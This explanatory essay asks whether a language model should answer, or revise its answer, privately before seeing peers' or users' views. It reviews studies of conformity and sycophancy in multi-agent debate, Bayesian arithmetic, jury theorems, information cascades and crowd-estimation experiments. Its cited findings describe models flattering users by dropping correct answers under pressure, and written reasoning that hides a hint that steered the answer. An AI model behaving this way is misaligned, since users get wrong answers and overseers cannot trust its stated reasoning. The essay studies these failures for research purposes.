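# Should an AI Revise Its Answer Privately Before Seeing Others' Views?

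## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write their answers piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text the model can see, called its *context*. The context often contains someone else's opinion on the question the model has to answer. The opinion may come from a user, or from other models when a program runs several on the same question and shares their answers. This arrangement is called *multi-agent debate* when the models answer, read each other's answers and answer again. The model can learn from a correct opinion, but a wrong one may lead it to drop a correct answer because others disagree, as people sometimes do. One possible remedy is to follow old advice for committees and have everyone write down an answer, and perhaps review it, before anybody speaks.

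Take a question that Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, use as an illustration: what is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands? The church is in Barcelona, so the answer is Madrid. Suppose a model gets this as a multiple-choice question with Rome among the options, and suppose that, left alone, it picks Madrid. Now add company. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, wrote a prompt for the purpose. Between the answer options and the closing "What is your answer?" they insert a notice that four other AI assistants have answered, with one line from each. The lines vary a little in wording and all name the same wrong letter, here the one for Rome. A lone user can push the same way by writing that they think it is Rome, and is the model sure? (Nobody should expect a strong current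 model to fall for this one. An easy question just keeps the example readable.)

### When the view arrives

*Exposure* is the moment when other people's or models' answers, opinions or arguments enter the context. In Hussain and Nielbo's prompt, exposure comes before the model has committed to an answer, so the conversation doesn't show what the model would have answered alone. Hussain and Nielbo find this out separately by running every model on every question with no peers in the prompt.

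Alternatively, the model answers first. It gives Madrid as its *private answer*, meaning its answer before seeing anyone else's view on the question, then reads the four answers of Rome, then gives a final answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "delayed receipt" and uses it to test whether a peer's message is influential because it is the first thing the model reads. Researchers who study how people take advice have long used the same sequence, which they call the Judge-Advisor System. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants make a prediction, see what one or several AIs predict, and then decide.

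When the other view comes from a user rather than peers, the model can answer either before or after the user objects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) sets out both conversations and identifies a problem with comparing them. An objection that follows the model's answer can be as bare as "are you sure?", but one that precedes any answer has to name an alternative, because there is nothing yet to object to. A researcher who compares the two orders may therefore also be comparing two different messages. Testing the effect of order requires keeping the message the same, so the paper adds a third conversation in which the objection follows the answer and names an alternative.

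The longest order adds a *private revision*, in which the model reconsiders its private answer before seeing any outside view. The program reminds the model that it said Madrid, asks it to reconsider, and only then shows it the four answers of Rome. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the parts of this sequence separately. Each model first answers in isolation. Three separate runs then start from that answer, all with the same request to reconsider. In the first, the model sees nothing from its peers. In the second it sees their answers, and in the third it sees their answers and reasoning. Comparing the runs gives an estimate of how much of a change is due to the peers and how much would have happened anyway. But no run has a model reconsider alone and then see its peers' answers, so the design cannot show whether a private revision protects an answer against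 the influence of peers' views the model sees later.

Some requests to think again are not private, because they convey an opinion about the answer. "I don't think that's right" counts as exposure even though it names no alternative. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) uses a neutral request as a baseline, "Please double-check your answer and give your final answer", though a model might conceivably read doubt into it.

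Studies also differ in whether the model's private answer is still in the context when it gives its final answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, either show the model its earlier answer or replace it with "xx". In Ni and Zou's three versions, the agent's own statement stays in the transcript, a placeholder hides it, or the agent makes no statement until its peers have spoken.

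A language model has no memory of a run beyond what someone copies into its next context. Kumaran and colleagues can therefore record a model's answer and confidence, restart it without either, and test how it responds to advice. In one experiment, they replace the model's first answer with a wrong one, presented as its own. Experimenters can't do this with people, who remember what they said. Forming a private answer, revising it privately and keeping it in view are therefore separate steps for a model, and an experiment that combines them cannot show which one caused the result.

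### What "private" can mean

The strictest privacy comes from a separate run, in which a fresh instance of the same model gets the question without the four peers' answers of Rome. Those answers cannot sway this *blinded copy* towards Rome, because its context contains nothing about the peers. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) gives models a tool for putting questions to such a copy. The tests of this method belong with the experiments on users. Christian and Mazor contrast it with telling the model to ignore a piece of information, or to answer as if it did not know it, which leaves the information in its context. Blinding fails if the prompt reveals the peers' view, for example by asking the copy whether the answer might be Rome.

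A weaker kind is reasoning that the model writes in the same conversation before it sees its peers' answers. The model works out that the church is in Barcelona, that Barcelona is in Spain, and that the answer is Madrid. Then four peers' answers, all Rome, are added to the same context, and the model produces its final answer from these and its own reasoning. The peers can influence this final answer but not the private one, and anyone who recorded the private answer can go back to it.

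A model can also write out its reasoning after seeing others' views. One of Hussain and Nielbo's instructions asks the model to reconsider the question "on its own merits", and another asks it to work through the question step by step before deciding. In both cases the four wrong answers appear just above the instruction, so the reasoning isn't really private. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review of whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, describes how a hint in the prompt can steer the answer while the written steps never mention it. Reasoning that doesn't mention the peers is therefore weak evidence that they had no influence.

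Researchers have tried to identify such influence in a model's reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) looks at reasoning that ends in a user's wrong suggestion and defines an anchor as a sentence that commits the model to it. A sentence counts as an anchor if cutting it and letting the model finish the reasoning again raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 50 percentage points. In the running example, an anchor might be a line granting that the user probably has the right country in mind. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which deals with questions about images, uses a checklist instead. One sign on the list is reasoning that reaches the correct answer by valid steps and then switches to the user's answer without citing new visual evidence. The checklist can flag bad reasoning even when the final answer is right.

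Reasoning done in view of the peers can still be useful, though it should not be treated as a private answer. A correct calculation is correct regardless of who sees it. Hussain and Nielbo treat a derivation as a source of information separate from the peers, with the necessary condition that only a correct derivation counts as evidence.

Whether an answer is private depends on what the model could see when it gave it. Social psychologists use "private" differently, to describe what goes on inside, when they distinguish private acceptance (coming round to a group's view) from public compliance (going along with the group). Ni and Zou borrow this distinction to ask whether a model that states the majority's answer still represents its own premise internally. Private answers also need not be statistically independent. Hao and colleagues point out that their five agents answer "independently"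 only in the sense that they do not communicate. Five copies of one model can still make the same mistake in five separate runs.

### What the others contribute, and who they are

A *stance* is a conclusion given without reasons, such as "The answer is Rome." A model that receives one has no reasoning to check. An *argument* gives reasons for its conclusion: the Sagrada Família is in Italy, the capital of Italy is Rome, so the answer is Rome. The first premise is false, and a model with the correct location of the church can find the error. A good argument can be checked in the same way, so changing an answer after seeing an argument can be reasonable, while making the same change after seeing a stance alone looks suspicious.

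The distinction between a stance and a reason is not always sharp. Hussain and Nielbo's scripted peers sometimes declare themselves "absolutely certain", which is still a stance, just a more confident one. In another version they add that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which is phrased like a reason but contains nothing to check. A stance can still be useful. If four competent peers independently arrived at the answer "Rome", their agreement would be some evidence for it, though how much is a theoretical question.

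*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between pressure and evidence in conversations with users. The pressure message claims that a wrong answer is right and asks whether the model is sure. The evidence message supplies a reference note, which in the running example could be an encyclopaedia paragraph placing the church in Barcelona. The paper uses "unsupported yielding" for giving up a correct answer under pressure alone, and "rational updating" for correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence. It also presents the same note as the user's own claim, which helps to separate a message's content from its source.

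The term for influence on an answer also depends on its source. Changing an answer to match what peers said is *conformity*. Agreeing with a user because the user holds the view, whatever its merits, is *sycophancy*. There is usually only one user, whom the model is supposed to help, but there are usually several peers, and a designer decides how many there are and what they may show each other. A designer who wants no influence among peers can keep every answer private and take a *majority vote*, the answer that most agents gave.

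Both words suggest a social motive, which an experiment may not have shown. Hu and Qu test for this by keeping the repeated wrong answer in the prompt but removing the speaker, so that the model reads only "The answer is X." If the model still changes its answer, the presence of a speaker cannot be the whole explanation. It is therefore safest to use "conformity" to describe the change in the answer, without implying a motive.

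### Why abandoned answers are only half the count

The obvious way to measure the damage is to find the share of a model's initially correct answers that are wrong after the push. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) calls this the *cave rate* and observes that most work on sycophancy measures only this. Lee also reports the *correction rate*, the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. Both rates apply to a second look as well as to a challenge or an exposure. Hussain and Nielbo's *resistance* and *receptivity* are narrower because they specify what the peers do.

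| Measure | The first answer was | What happens in between | Share counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave rate | right | a challenge, exposure or second look | answers that end up wrong |
| Correction rate | wrong | a challenge, exposure or second look | answers that end up right |
| Resistance | right | peers unanimously assert a wrong answer | answers the model keeps |
| Receptivity | wrong | peers unanimously assert the right answer | answers the model gives up for the right one |

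A model that moves from Madrid to Paris after four peers said Rome has caved, and its resistance falls, but it has not conformed.

Here is how the cave rate misleads when it stands alone. Two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first never changes an answer, so its cave rate is zero and it finishes on 70. The second caves on a tenth of its right answers, losing 7, and corrects four tenths of its wrong ones, gaining 12. It finishes on 75. Anyone who looks only at abandoned answers will prefer the first model, which has learned nothing from anybody. (Whether a given pair of rates helps or hurts depends on how often the model was right to begin with, by a break-even rule that Lee writes down.)

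An experiment in which the peers are always wrong has the same limitation. Hussain and Nielbo borrow the psychologist Richard Willis's distinction between independence, which is judging each claim on its merits, and anticonformity, which is refusing to change position. The two can be told apart only when the peers are right.

A private answer, with or without a private revision, can be judged by the accuracy of the final answer and by the model's resistance to unwarranted pressure, meaning pressure that brings no good reason to change. A model can do very well on one and very badly on the other. Suppose its peers are right on 95 questions in 100, and it is right on 70 by itself. If it always copies them, it scores 95 but has zero resistance. If it always ignores them, it scores 70 with perfect resistance. Copying is the better choice as long as the peers stay that accurate, but a very bad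 one once somebody can choose what they assert.

A private answer could also make a model more attached to its first answer, which would raise its resistance and lower its receptivity. Its accuracy could then rise or fall. The stronger hope is that working out its own answer in advance helps a model tell whether it is right, so that it keeps correct answers more often while still giving up wrong ones at least as often as before.

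## When the order of thinking and listening should matter in theory

For an ideal reasoner, it makes no difference whether thinking or listening comes first. Such a reasoner, called a *Bayesian*, holds a degree of confidence in each possible answer and changes it by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The reasoner multiplies the current odds on an answer by the chance of seeing the new evidence if the answer is right, divided by the chance of seeing it if the answer is wrong.

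In a two-option version of the Sagrada Família question, Madrid and Rome start out equally likely. The reasoner's own thinking, which is right on 70% of such questions, points to Madrid, so the odds on Madrid become 7/3. Then a source that is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the reasoner's, says Rome. It would say Rome 2 times in 10 if the answer were Madrid and 8 times in 10 if it were Rome, so the new odds are 7/3 × 2/8 = 14/24, or about 37% confidence in Madrid. If the source speaks first, the odds become 2/8 and the reasoner's own thinking then multiplies them by 7/3, which again gives about 37%.

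The combined probability is the same whichever source comes first, even if the sources aren't independent, though independence makes the arithmetic shorter. When two sources tend to make the same mistakes, the reasoner has to consider how likely the second is to say Rome given what the first said. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest version, in which people hold equally good clues and what they should believe depends only on how many more clues point one way than the other.

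A private revision would also change nothing here, because an ideal reasoner has already learned all it can from its evidence. So the order can matter only if the reasoner is not ideal, or if someone will combine its answer with other people's.

A reasoner can easily fall short by giving too much weight to either the source's view or its own. Suppose it sees "Rome" first, this shifts its own thinking towards Rome, and it then counts the source's view again as separate evidence. If the shift is as strong as the evidence itself, the calculation becomes 7/3 × 2/8 × 2/8, and confidence in Madrid drops to 13%. Answering privately first prevents this mistake, because the reasoner fixes its 7/3 before seeing the source's view. But it may then treat its own recorded answer as a further reason to believe that answer, which counts the 7/3 twice and leaves its confidence in Madrid at 58%. With these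 numbers, counting its own answer twice is the worse mistake. The reasoner would choose Rome at 13%, just as it would at 37%, but at 58% it keeps Madrid, which has a 37% chance of being right.

### Votes and averages

When somebody pools the answers, the order of thinking and listening can matter even for ideal reasoners, because an answer usually contains less information than the evidence behind it.

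If five voters each have a 70% chance of being right on a two-option question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. That is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right (0.309, 0.360 and 0.168). If four of the voters merely repeat the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as one voter alone. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, he assumed that all voters have the same probability of being right, above one half, and that their successes are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority of an odd-sized group is right rises towards 1 as the group grows.

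Secret voting does not make the second assumption true. Voters who never meet may still have heard the same lying witness, learned the same misleading concepts or sat in the same overheated courtroom, and any of these can lead them to the same error. The encyclopedia gives a more modest theorem for this situation, in which adding voters does not help on misleading questions, meaning those that the typical voter gets wrong more often than right.

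Suppose each voter is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. A majority of five is then right about 75% of the time, compared with 84% if each voter had an independent 70% chance on every question. Even a majority of five million would be right only 75% of the time. Answering privately stops voters from influencing each other, but it doesn't change what they already had in common, and several copies of one language model have nearly everything in common.

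Thinking privately can also keep agents from combining useful evidence. Suppose one agent knows that a church is in Barcelona and another knows that Barcelona is in Spain. Neither can work out alone which country the church is in, and voting on their private guesses won't combine the two facts. The encyclopedia describes a tradeoff in which discussion makes the participants more alike but also gives each of them more sources to reason from. A group whose members start with the same information gains little from talking.

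Averages of numerical estimates obey a similar arithmetic. Suppose each of n judges is right on average, with error variance σ² (the typical squared error), and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains n terms of size σ² and n(n − 1) terms of size ρσ², all divided by n², which simplifies to

(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Averaging five judges with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's σ². If their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.6, the variance is 0.68σ², about what 1.5 independent judges would achieve. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the variance cannot fall below ρσ². A thousand judges with that correlation are equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

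Exposure makes estimates more alike, but that doesn't necessarily harm a crowd. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) shows why with an identity it credits to Page. The squared error of the crowd's average equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, which is the variance of the estimates around their own average. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people estimate it, first privately and then after each has moved halfway towards the group's average of 110.

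| | Estimates | Average individual error | Diversity | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 90, 100, 140 | 567 | 467 | 100 |
| After exposure | 100, 105, 125 | 217 | 117 | 100 |

The crowd has lost three quarters of its diversity, its members are on average much closer to the truth, and the crowd is exactly as accurate as before. For a given level of individual error, more diversity makes a crowd more accurate, but seeing others' views changes both diversity and individual error. Influence harms a crowd's accuracy when it moves the average away from the truth.

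Whether discussion makes a group's estimate more accurate depends on who influences whom. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks*, analyse groups whose members start with independent estimates and then average them with their neighbours'. Influence works by changing how much each first estimate counts in the final result. Suppose two judges have error variances of 1 and 4. A plain average of their estimates has a variance of 1.25. If discussion gives the better judge 80% of the weight, the variance falls to 0.8, the lowest possible. If the worse judge gets 80%, it rises to 2.6. When everyone is equally accurate, influence cannot improve on the plain average.

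Tian and colleagues also show that, in a network without dominant members, the group gains if its more accurate members are harder to sway than the rest. To help in this way, a private answer has to make agents who are right harder to sway than agents who are wrong. If it makes all agents equally resistant, the weights in such a network stay equal and the average does not improve.

In a simulation by Mavrodiev and colleagues, attachment to first estimates helps some crowds and harms others. Each agent's estimate is pulled both towards the crowd's average and back towards the agent's own first estimate. Guesses at unfamiliar quantities tend to include a few enormous ones that raise the average above the typical guess, so agents who move towards the average push the typical guess up. This helps a crowd that began far too low, so strong attachment to first estimates harms it. The same attachment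 helps a crowd that began too high or only slightly too low. The agents can't tell which kind of crowd they are in without knowing the correct answer.

### Answering in turn

A vote collects all the answers at once. When agents speak one after another and each hears the earlier answers, even ideal reasoners can fail to use most of what they collectively know. Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained how.

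In this example, the true answer is Madrid and the only alternative is Rome. Each agent has a private clue that is right with probability 2/3. It sees the earlier answers but not the clues behind them, and gives whichever answer is more probable, tossing a coin if the odds are even. The first agent follows its clue, so it says Rome with probability 1/3. If it does, the second agent also says Rome whenever its own clue points there, which happens with probability 1/3. With probability 2/3 its clue points to Madrid, which cancels the clue it inferred from the first answer, so it tosses a coin and says Rome half the time. The second agent therefore repeats the error with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and both say Rome with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. By the same reasoning, both say Madrid with probability 5/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, and the third agent is in the same position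 as the first.

A third agent has heard Rome twice and holds a clue for Madrid. Two answers of Rome are 5/2 times as likely if Rome is correct as if Madrid is, and the agent's own clue favours Madrid by 2 to 1. That leaves odds of 5 to 4 on Rome, so it says Rome. It would also have said Rome if its clue had favoured Rome. This is an *information cascade*, in which an agent's best choice no longer depends on its private information. Because the third agent's answer reveals nothing about its clue, the fourth agent faces the same choice and also says Rome, as does every agent after it. A hundred agents may say Rome because of the first two answers, one of which may have been decided by a coin flip.

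With these clues, the line eventually settles on the right answer with probability 5/7, about 71%, compared with 67% for an agent that listens to nobody. A private vote among five agents with clues of the same quality is right 79% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right more than 99.9% of the time. Each agent in the cascade does the best it can for itself, so the loss doesn't come from weak will or excessive politeness. The agents further down the line lose out because they never hear the clues that earlier agents kept to themselves.

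Bikhchandani and colleagues work through a case in which the second agent slightly overrates its own information and so follows its own clue in a tie instead of tossing a coin. Every later agent then does better on average. If all agents settled ties that way, the probability of a wrong cascade beginning after two answers would be 1/9 rather than 2/9, and the line would end up right 80% of the time. The individual loses nothing, because in a tie either answer is equally good. In theory, then, there is a reason to lean a little towards a private answer, but the benefit goes to whoever reads the answer next.

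Changing what agents pass on has a larger effect. If they share the clues themselves, agents far enough down the line become practically certain of the truth. Reporting a degree of confidence can do nearly as well. A second agent that says "50%" reveals that its clue disagreed with the first agent's, which others couldn't tell if it just said "Rome". Banerjee's model is an exception. Its agents choose from a continuous scale, but they are rewarded only for an exact hit, so they copy each other anyway. Speaking order matters as well. When the first speaker is even slightly better informed than the rest, the second defers at once and the whole line's answer depends on a single clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior.

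Cascades are also easy to break. Odds of 5 to 4 reflect little confidence, so one more public clue can be enough to make the next agent rely on its own information again. A long run of identical answers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a dissenter with real evidence deserves more weight than the length of the run suggests.

The cascade model fits set-ups in which agents answer in turn or pass a single draft down a line. It does not fit the start of multi-agent debate in its usual form, because the models give their first answers before they influence one another, and a designer who has kept those answers can still count them as votes.

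### When a round of changes pays

For one agent with a chance to change its mind, the accounts are shorter. Write a for the share of questions it has right at the start, c for its correction rate and k for its cave rate. A round of changes repairs c of the wrong answers and ruins k of the right ones, so accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak.

This is positive only if a < c/(c + k), the break-even rule that Lee takes from a study of second looks in small language models. With c = 0.30 and k = 0.10, the break-even point is 75%. An agent that starts at 60% gains 12 points from corrections and loses 6 by caving, for a net gain of 6. One that starts at 80% gains 6 and loses 8, for a net loss of 2, because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to abandon, even though c and k are the same.

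The rule agrees with the earlier Bayesian calculation, in which an agent with 70% accuracy had a 37% chance of being right when it disagreed with the source. If an agent always copies an independent source that is right 80% of the time on two-option questions, then c = 0.80 and k = 0.20. Copying therefore improves the agent's accuracy whenever it would be right less than 80% of the time on its own.

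If the round were repeated and the two rates stayed fixed, an agent that began at 60% would rise to 66% and then to about 70%, while one that began at 80% would fall to 78% and then to about 77%, with both approaching 75%. (An account of debate among models as a *martingale*, a process with no expected drift, describes the special case in which gains and losses already balance.) Real rates won't stay fixed, because agents correct the easy mistakes first. Still, the calculation shows that further rounds have no general tendency to improve answers. Another round helps an agent that is below its break-even point, or one that can tell which of its answers need changing.

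Because of that last ability, a private answer could do more than delay exposure to others' views. If working out the answer first lowers k but not c, the break-even point rises and exposure becomes safer. With c still at 0.30 and k down to 0.05, the break-even point is about 86%, and the agent that started at 80% now gains 2 points. If c falls in proportion to k, the break-even point does not move, and the private answer only makes all changes rarer.

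### Whether an answer can count in its own favour

The Bayesian calculation at the start gave the reasoner's thinking a weight of 70% because the reasoner is right that often on such questions. The weight was not based on what the reasoner knew about churches. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to respond to an objection. Their usual test case is a *peer*, someone who has the same evidence and is equally good at judging it.

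Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a principle he calls Independence, which says that in deciding how far to trust an opposing view, one should not rely on the reasoning behind one's own. Otherwise someone who thinks the answer is Madrid could dismiss a critic who says Rome simply because the critic disagrees. In Christensen's example, two friends with equally good records work out in their heads what each owes on a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. The first should now think the two figures about equally likely.

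A variant of the case seems to count against his view. The first friend has worked the sum on paper, checked it, and repeated it several ways on a reliable calculator. The other claims to have done the same and still reports $45. Most people feel that the first friend may keep believing the answer is $43, and critics conclude from this that the reasoning behind an answer can support it.

Christensen denies it. Two people who had really been that careful would almost never disagree, so something strange must have happened, such as a joke, a lie, or a lapse of attention. Each person can rule out more of these for themselves than for the other. This argument doesn't rely on the figure of $43, so the first friend could have written the argument down before the bill arrived. On this view, a person can appeal to facts about how they reasoned but not to the conclusion they reached.

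For an AI, then, a record of how it reached a private answer is more valuable than the answer itself. If the record shows that the model worked the problem by two methods, and that answers reached this way are right 95% of the time, the model can reasonably count that against a peer's conflicting answer. A private revision therefore deserves extra weight to the extent that it rules out ordinary slips. The argument from self-knowledge applies poorly to an AI, because a person remembers being sober and sincere, while a model that reads in its context that it earlier chose Madrid has no such memory. If an identical copy followed the same procedure and chose Rome, the procedure gives no reason to prefer either answer.

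Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that giving peers' opinions equal weight discards evidence. Suppose the shared evidence really supports 20% confidence in some claim. One peer reads it correctly and the other arrives at 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, regardless of what the evidence supports. Kelly proposes the *total evidence view*, on which the original evidence and the peers' opinions both count, in proportions that vary from case to case.

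His best illustration is a mathematician who finds a valid proof, shows it separately to several respected colleagues, and hears from each that it is unsound. She ought to become less confident, because their verdicts are evidence that she has made a mistake. But the proof is still very strong evidence too, and a colleague's mistake doesn't cancel it. Kelly had earlier held, in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), that disagreement gives no good reason to change one's original view.

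Christensen replies that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and isn't meant to correct earlier mistakes. The peer who misread the evidence still has an unreasonable belief at 50%, because the original evidence should have moved him further. Christensen adds that a person's own opinion gives that person almost no evidence. Noticing "I got $43" gives someone no new reason to believe $43, but hearing the same figure from a friend does. An agent that treats its own opinion as new evidence makes the stubborn mistake from the Bayesian example.

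On Kelly's view, an agent should record its reasoning. An agent that keeps only the answer "Madrid" can only count opinions, including its own, and four peers who disagree will outnumber it. Keeping the steps from church to city to country preserves the original evidence, which the agent can weigh against their opinions. How much the four should count depends on how they reached their view. Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and a few people who arrive at a belief separately can be better evidence than millions who took it from one another.

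Kelly's position is less useful as advice because it favours whoever has read the evidence correctly, and he grants that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning from the inside. An instruction to stand firm when right doesn't help an agent that cannot tell whether it is right. A designer has to rely on what can be checked, which is often a track record. Kelly's point is more useful in practice when the reasoning itself can be checked, as with a proof or a calculation.

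In a later paper, *Formulating Independence* (2019), Christensen asks a reasoner to regard herself as a measuring instrument, an approach that suits the track record well. In his example, Alicia draws a valid conclusion and is 99% sure of it, then learns that someone has slipped her a drug that makes her confident conclusions of this sort wrong 30% of the time. She should drop to about 70%, even though her logic was perfect this time. People seldom have such figures about themselves, but anyone with an answer key can collect them for a language model by checking how often it is right when it reports 99% confidence.

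Rechecking still poses a problem for Independence. Brauer (2023), in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, observes that "the reasoning behind" a belief could mean one particular run of reasoning or every run of that type. He argues that the principle is false if it rules out the whole type and extremely weak if it rules out just the one run. In the restaurant case, if the principle rules out only the first calculation, the diner can redo the sum, get $43 again and use the new run to dismiss the friend's answer. If it rules out all such calculations, redoing the sum can never help settle the matter, although it is the obvious thing to do.

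Christensen had already chosen a wide reading, which requires the assessment of reliability to set aside the evidence's direct bearing on the question, not just one episode of thinking about it. Neither the wide nor the narrow reading restricts a private revision, because nobody has disagreed yet. Once the peers have given their views, Christensen would let the agent cite the fact that it rechecked and how often such rechecks are right. Kelly would also let it cite what the recheck found.

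## Experiments with people who judged before or after seeing others' views

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Each person answered after everyone else in the room, all secretly working for Asch, had named the same wrong line. People judging alone almost never made a mistake, but those who heard the others first gave the group's wrong answer about a third of the time.

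Asch's participants heard the others' answers before giving their own, and the right answer was obvious. In most later experiments on crowds, the questions are hard and everyone first writes down an estimate alone. The researchers then measure whether the estimates get better or worse after people see or discuss each other's estimates.

### Crowds that see each other's estimates

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of 12, six questions that people could only make educated guesses about, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student sat in an isolated cubicle and answered every question five times in a row, earning money for each estimate within 40% of the truth and more for closer ones. Before each new attempt,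 the students saw the group's average on two of the questions, all 12 individual estimates on another two, and nothing about the others' estimates on the other two.

When students could see others' estimates, the diversity of the group's estimates fell steeply, while the error of its average hardly changed. The true value also lay closer to the edge of the group's range. Ideally, six of the 12 estimates fall on each side of the true value, but the smaller side had about one fewer estimate in these groups than in groups that saw nothing. The students also grew more confident. Anyone who consulted such a group afterwards would have found confident people in close agreement, and could not have told that they agreed because they had seen each other's answers.

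The harm is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Lorenz and colleagues report that the crowd's error shrank slightly, especially when students saw the average, although Mavrodiev and colleagues, who built their simulation on this experiment, write that it grew. As in the earlier example with three estimates, diversity fell while the crowd's error stayed about the same. The students' estimates must therefore have moved closer to the truth on average, so some of their added confidence may have been justified.

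The slight improvement is probably partly due to the choice of questions. The true number of murders was 198. A few huge guesses raised the average of the first estimates to 838, while their geometric mean, which outliers affect much less, was 174. The geometric mean was too low on all six questions, and in the simulation, crowds like this benefit from a pull towards the average.

The students' first estimates, made before they had seen any information about the group's, were already less spread out on questions where they knew such information would be shared, mainly the questions about crime. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have felt uneasy about standing out. If so, a private answer can lose some of its independence just because the person giving it expects an audience.

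### Crowds that talk

Other experiments found that social influence can make estimates more accurate. Joshua Becker and colleagues (2017) placed people in networks and let them revise their estimates after seeing their neighbours' estimates. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, the crowd's average became more accurate, partly because people with better first estimates moved less. Tian and colleagues' theory predicts a gain under exactly that condition. When everyone could see one central person's estimate, the outcome depended on how good that estimate was. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015) let people discuss the questions, and their estimates also improved.

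Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, ran a much larger experiment with 5,180 people in the audience of a public event. A speaker asked eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave people 20 seconds to answer each. The audience then formed groups of five, which discussed four of the questions and had one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

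After the discussions, the average individual's error was 31% smaller. Pooling the groups' agreed answers worked even better, and the average of four of them had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. Yet a single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' initial estimates, so much of the gain came from combining several separate debates. Discussion made estimates more similar within each group but more different between groups. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised estimates from people who had all been in different groups, the error was 26% smaller than when they took the same number of people from fewer groups. Keeping the groups separate helped this crowd in roughly the same way that private answers help a vote.

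The participants had also had a second chance to think, but that explains little. On the four questions that nobody discussed, answering again cut the crowd's error by less than 3%. (Every group discussed the same four questions, so part of the difference could lie in the questions themselves.)

These people exchanged arguments, while Lorenz's students saw only stances, and that difference matters. Navajas and colleagues tried seven simple formulas for combining five first estimates into one, including the average, the median and giving more weight to confident members. None was as accurate as the answers the groups agreed on. In a laboratory follow-up, 100 participants rated how they had reached agreement on a scale from 0 to 10. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored 7.7, well above averaging, while following the person least willing to change their answer scored lowest. People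 may flatter themselves in such ratings, but the failure of the formulas also suggests that the groups reasoned together.

### Why influence helps some crowds and harms others

Much of the conflict between these findings comes down to the shape of the first estimates, according to Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*. They reanalysed four experiments, including those of Lorenz, Becker and Gürçay, in which 2,885 people had worked on 54 estimation tasks. In their model, influence moves weight from the crowd as a whole to one member. If that member's first estimate is a₁, the plain average of all first estimates is ā, and the member's extra share of the weight is ω, the crowd ends up at

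ωa₁ + (1 − ω)ā.

If ten people guess a quantity whose true value is 100, and their guesses run evenly from 55 to 145, the plain average is exactly right and giving any one person extra weight makes it less accurate. If nine of them instead guess 80 and one guesses 2,000, the plain average is 272. Suppose discussion then gives one of the nine a third of the total weight, with the rest shared equally among all ten. The average falls to 208, which is closer to 100 but still far off. Because nine of the ten guessed 80, giving this extra weight to a random member improves the average nine times in ten.

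The experiments supported this. Groups were more likely to improve through interaction when the first estimates had a long tail of very high guesses, as they did on most questions. When the estimates followed a bell curve, giving everyone equal influence worked better.

Almaatouq and colleagues say their model deals with how often influence brings a crowd closer to the truth, not how large the crowd's errors are. In the tenth case of the example, the person who guessed 2,000 gets the extra weight and the result is 848. This one case more than doubles the expected squared error.

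Taking the median of the ten private answers is also a safer remedy. In the example, the median is 80, which is closer to the truth than either 272 or 208, and finding it requires no discussion. For the murder question in Zurich, the median first estimate was 170 and the average was 838, while the true number was 198. Some of the apparent benefit of social influence may therefore come from correcting the plain average, which a better formula could do using the private answers alone. That wouldn't explain the success of Navajas's groups, though, because the median was one of the seven formulas they beat.

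### Answering before advice or after it

Lorenz, Becker, Gürçay and Navajas all had people answer alone first, and none of them ran a comparison group that saw others' views before answering. Their results show that a set of private answers is useful, but they can't show whether answering alone first makes a person better at using others' views.

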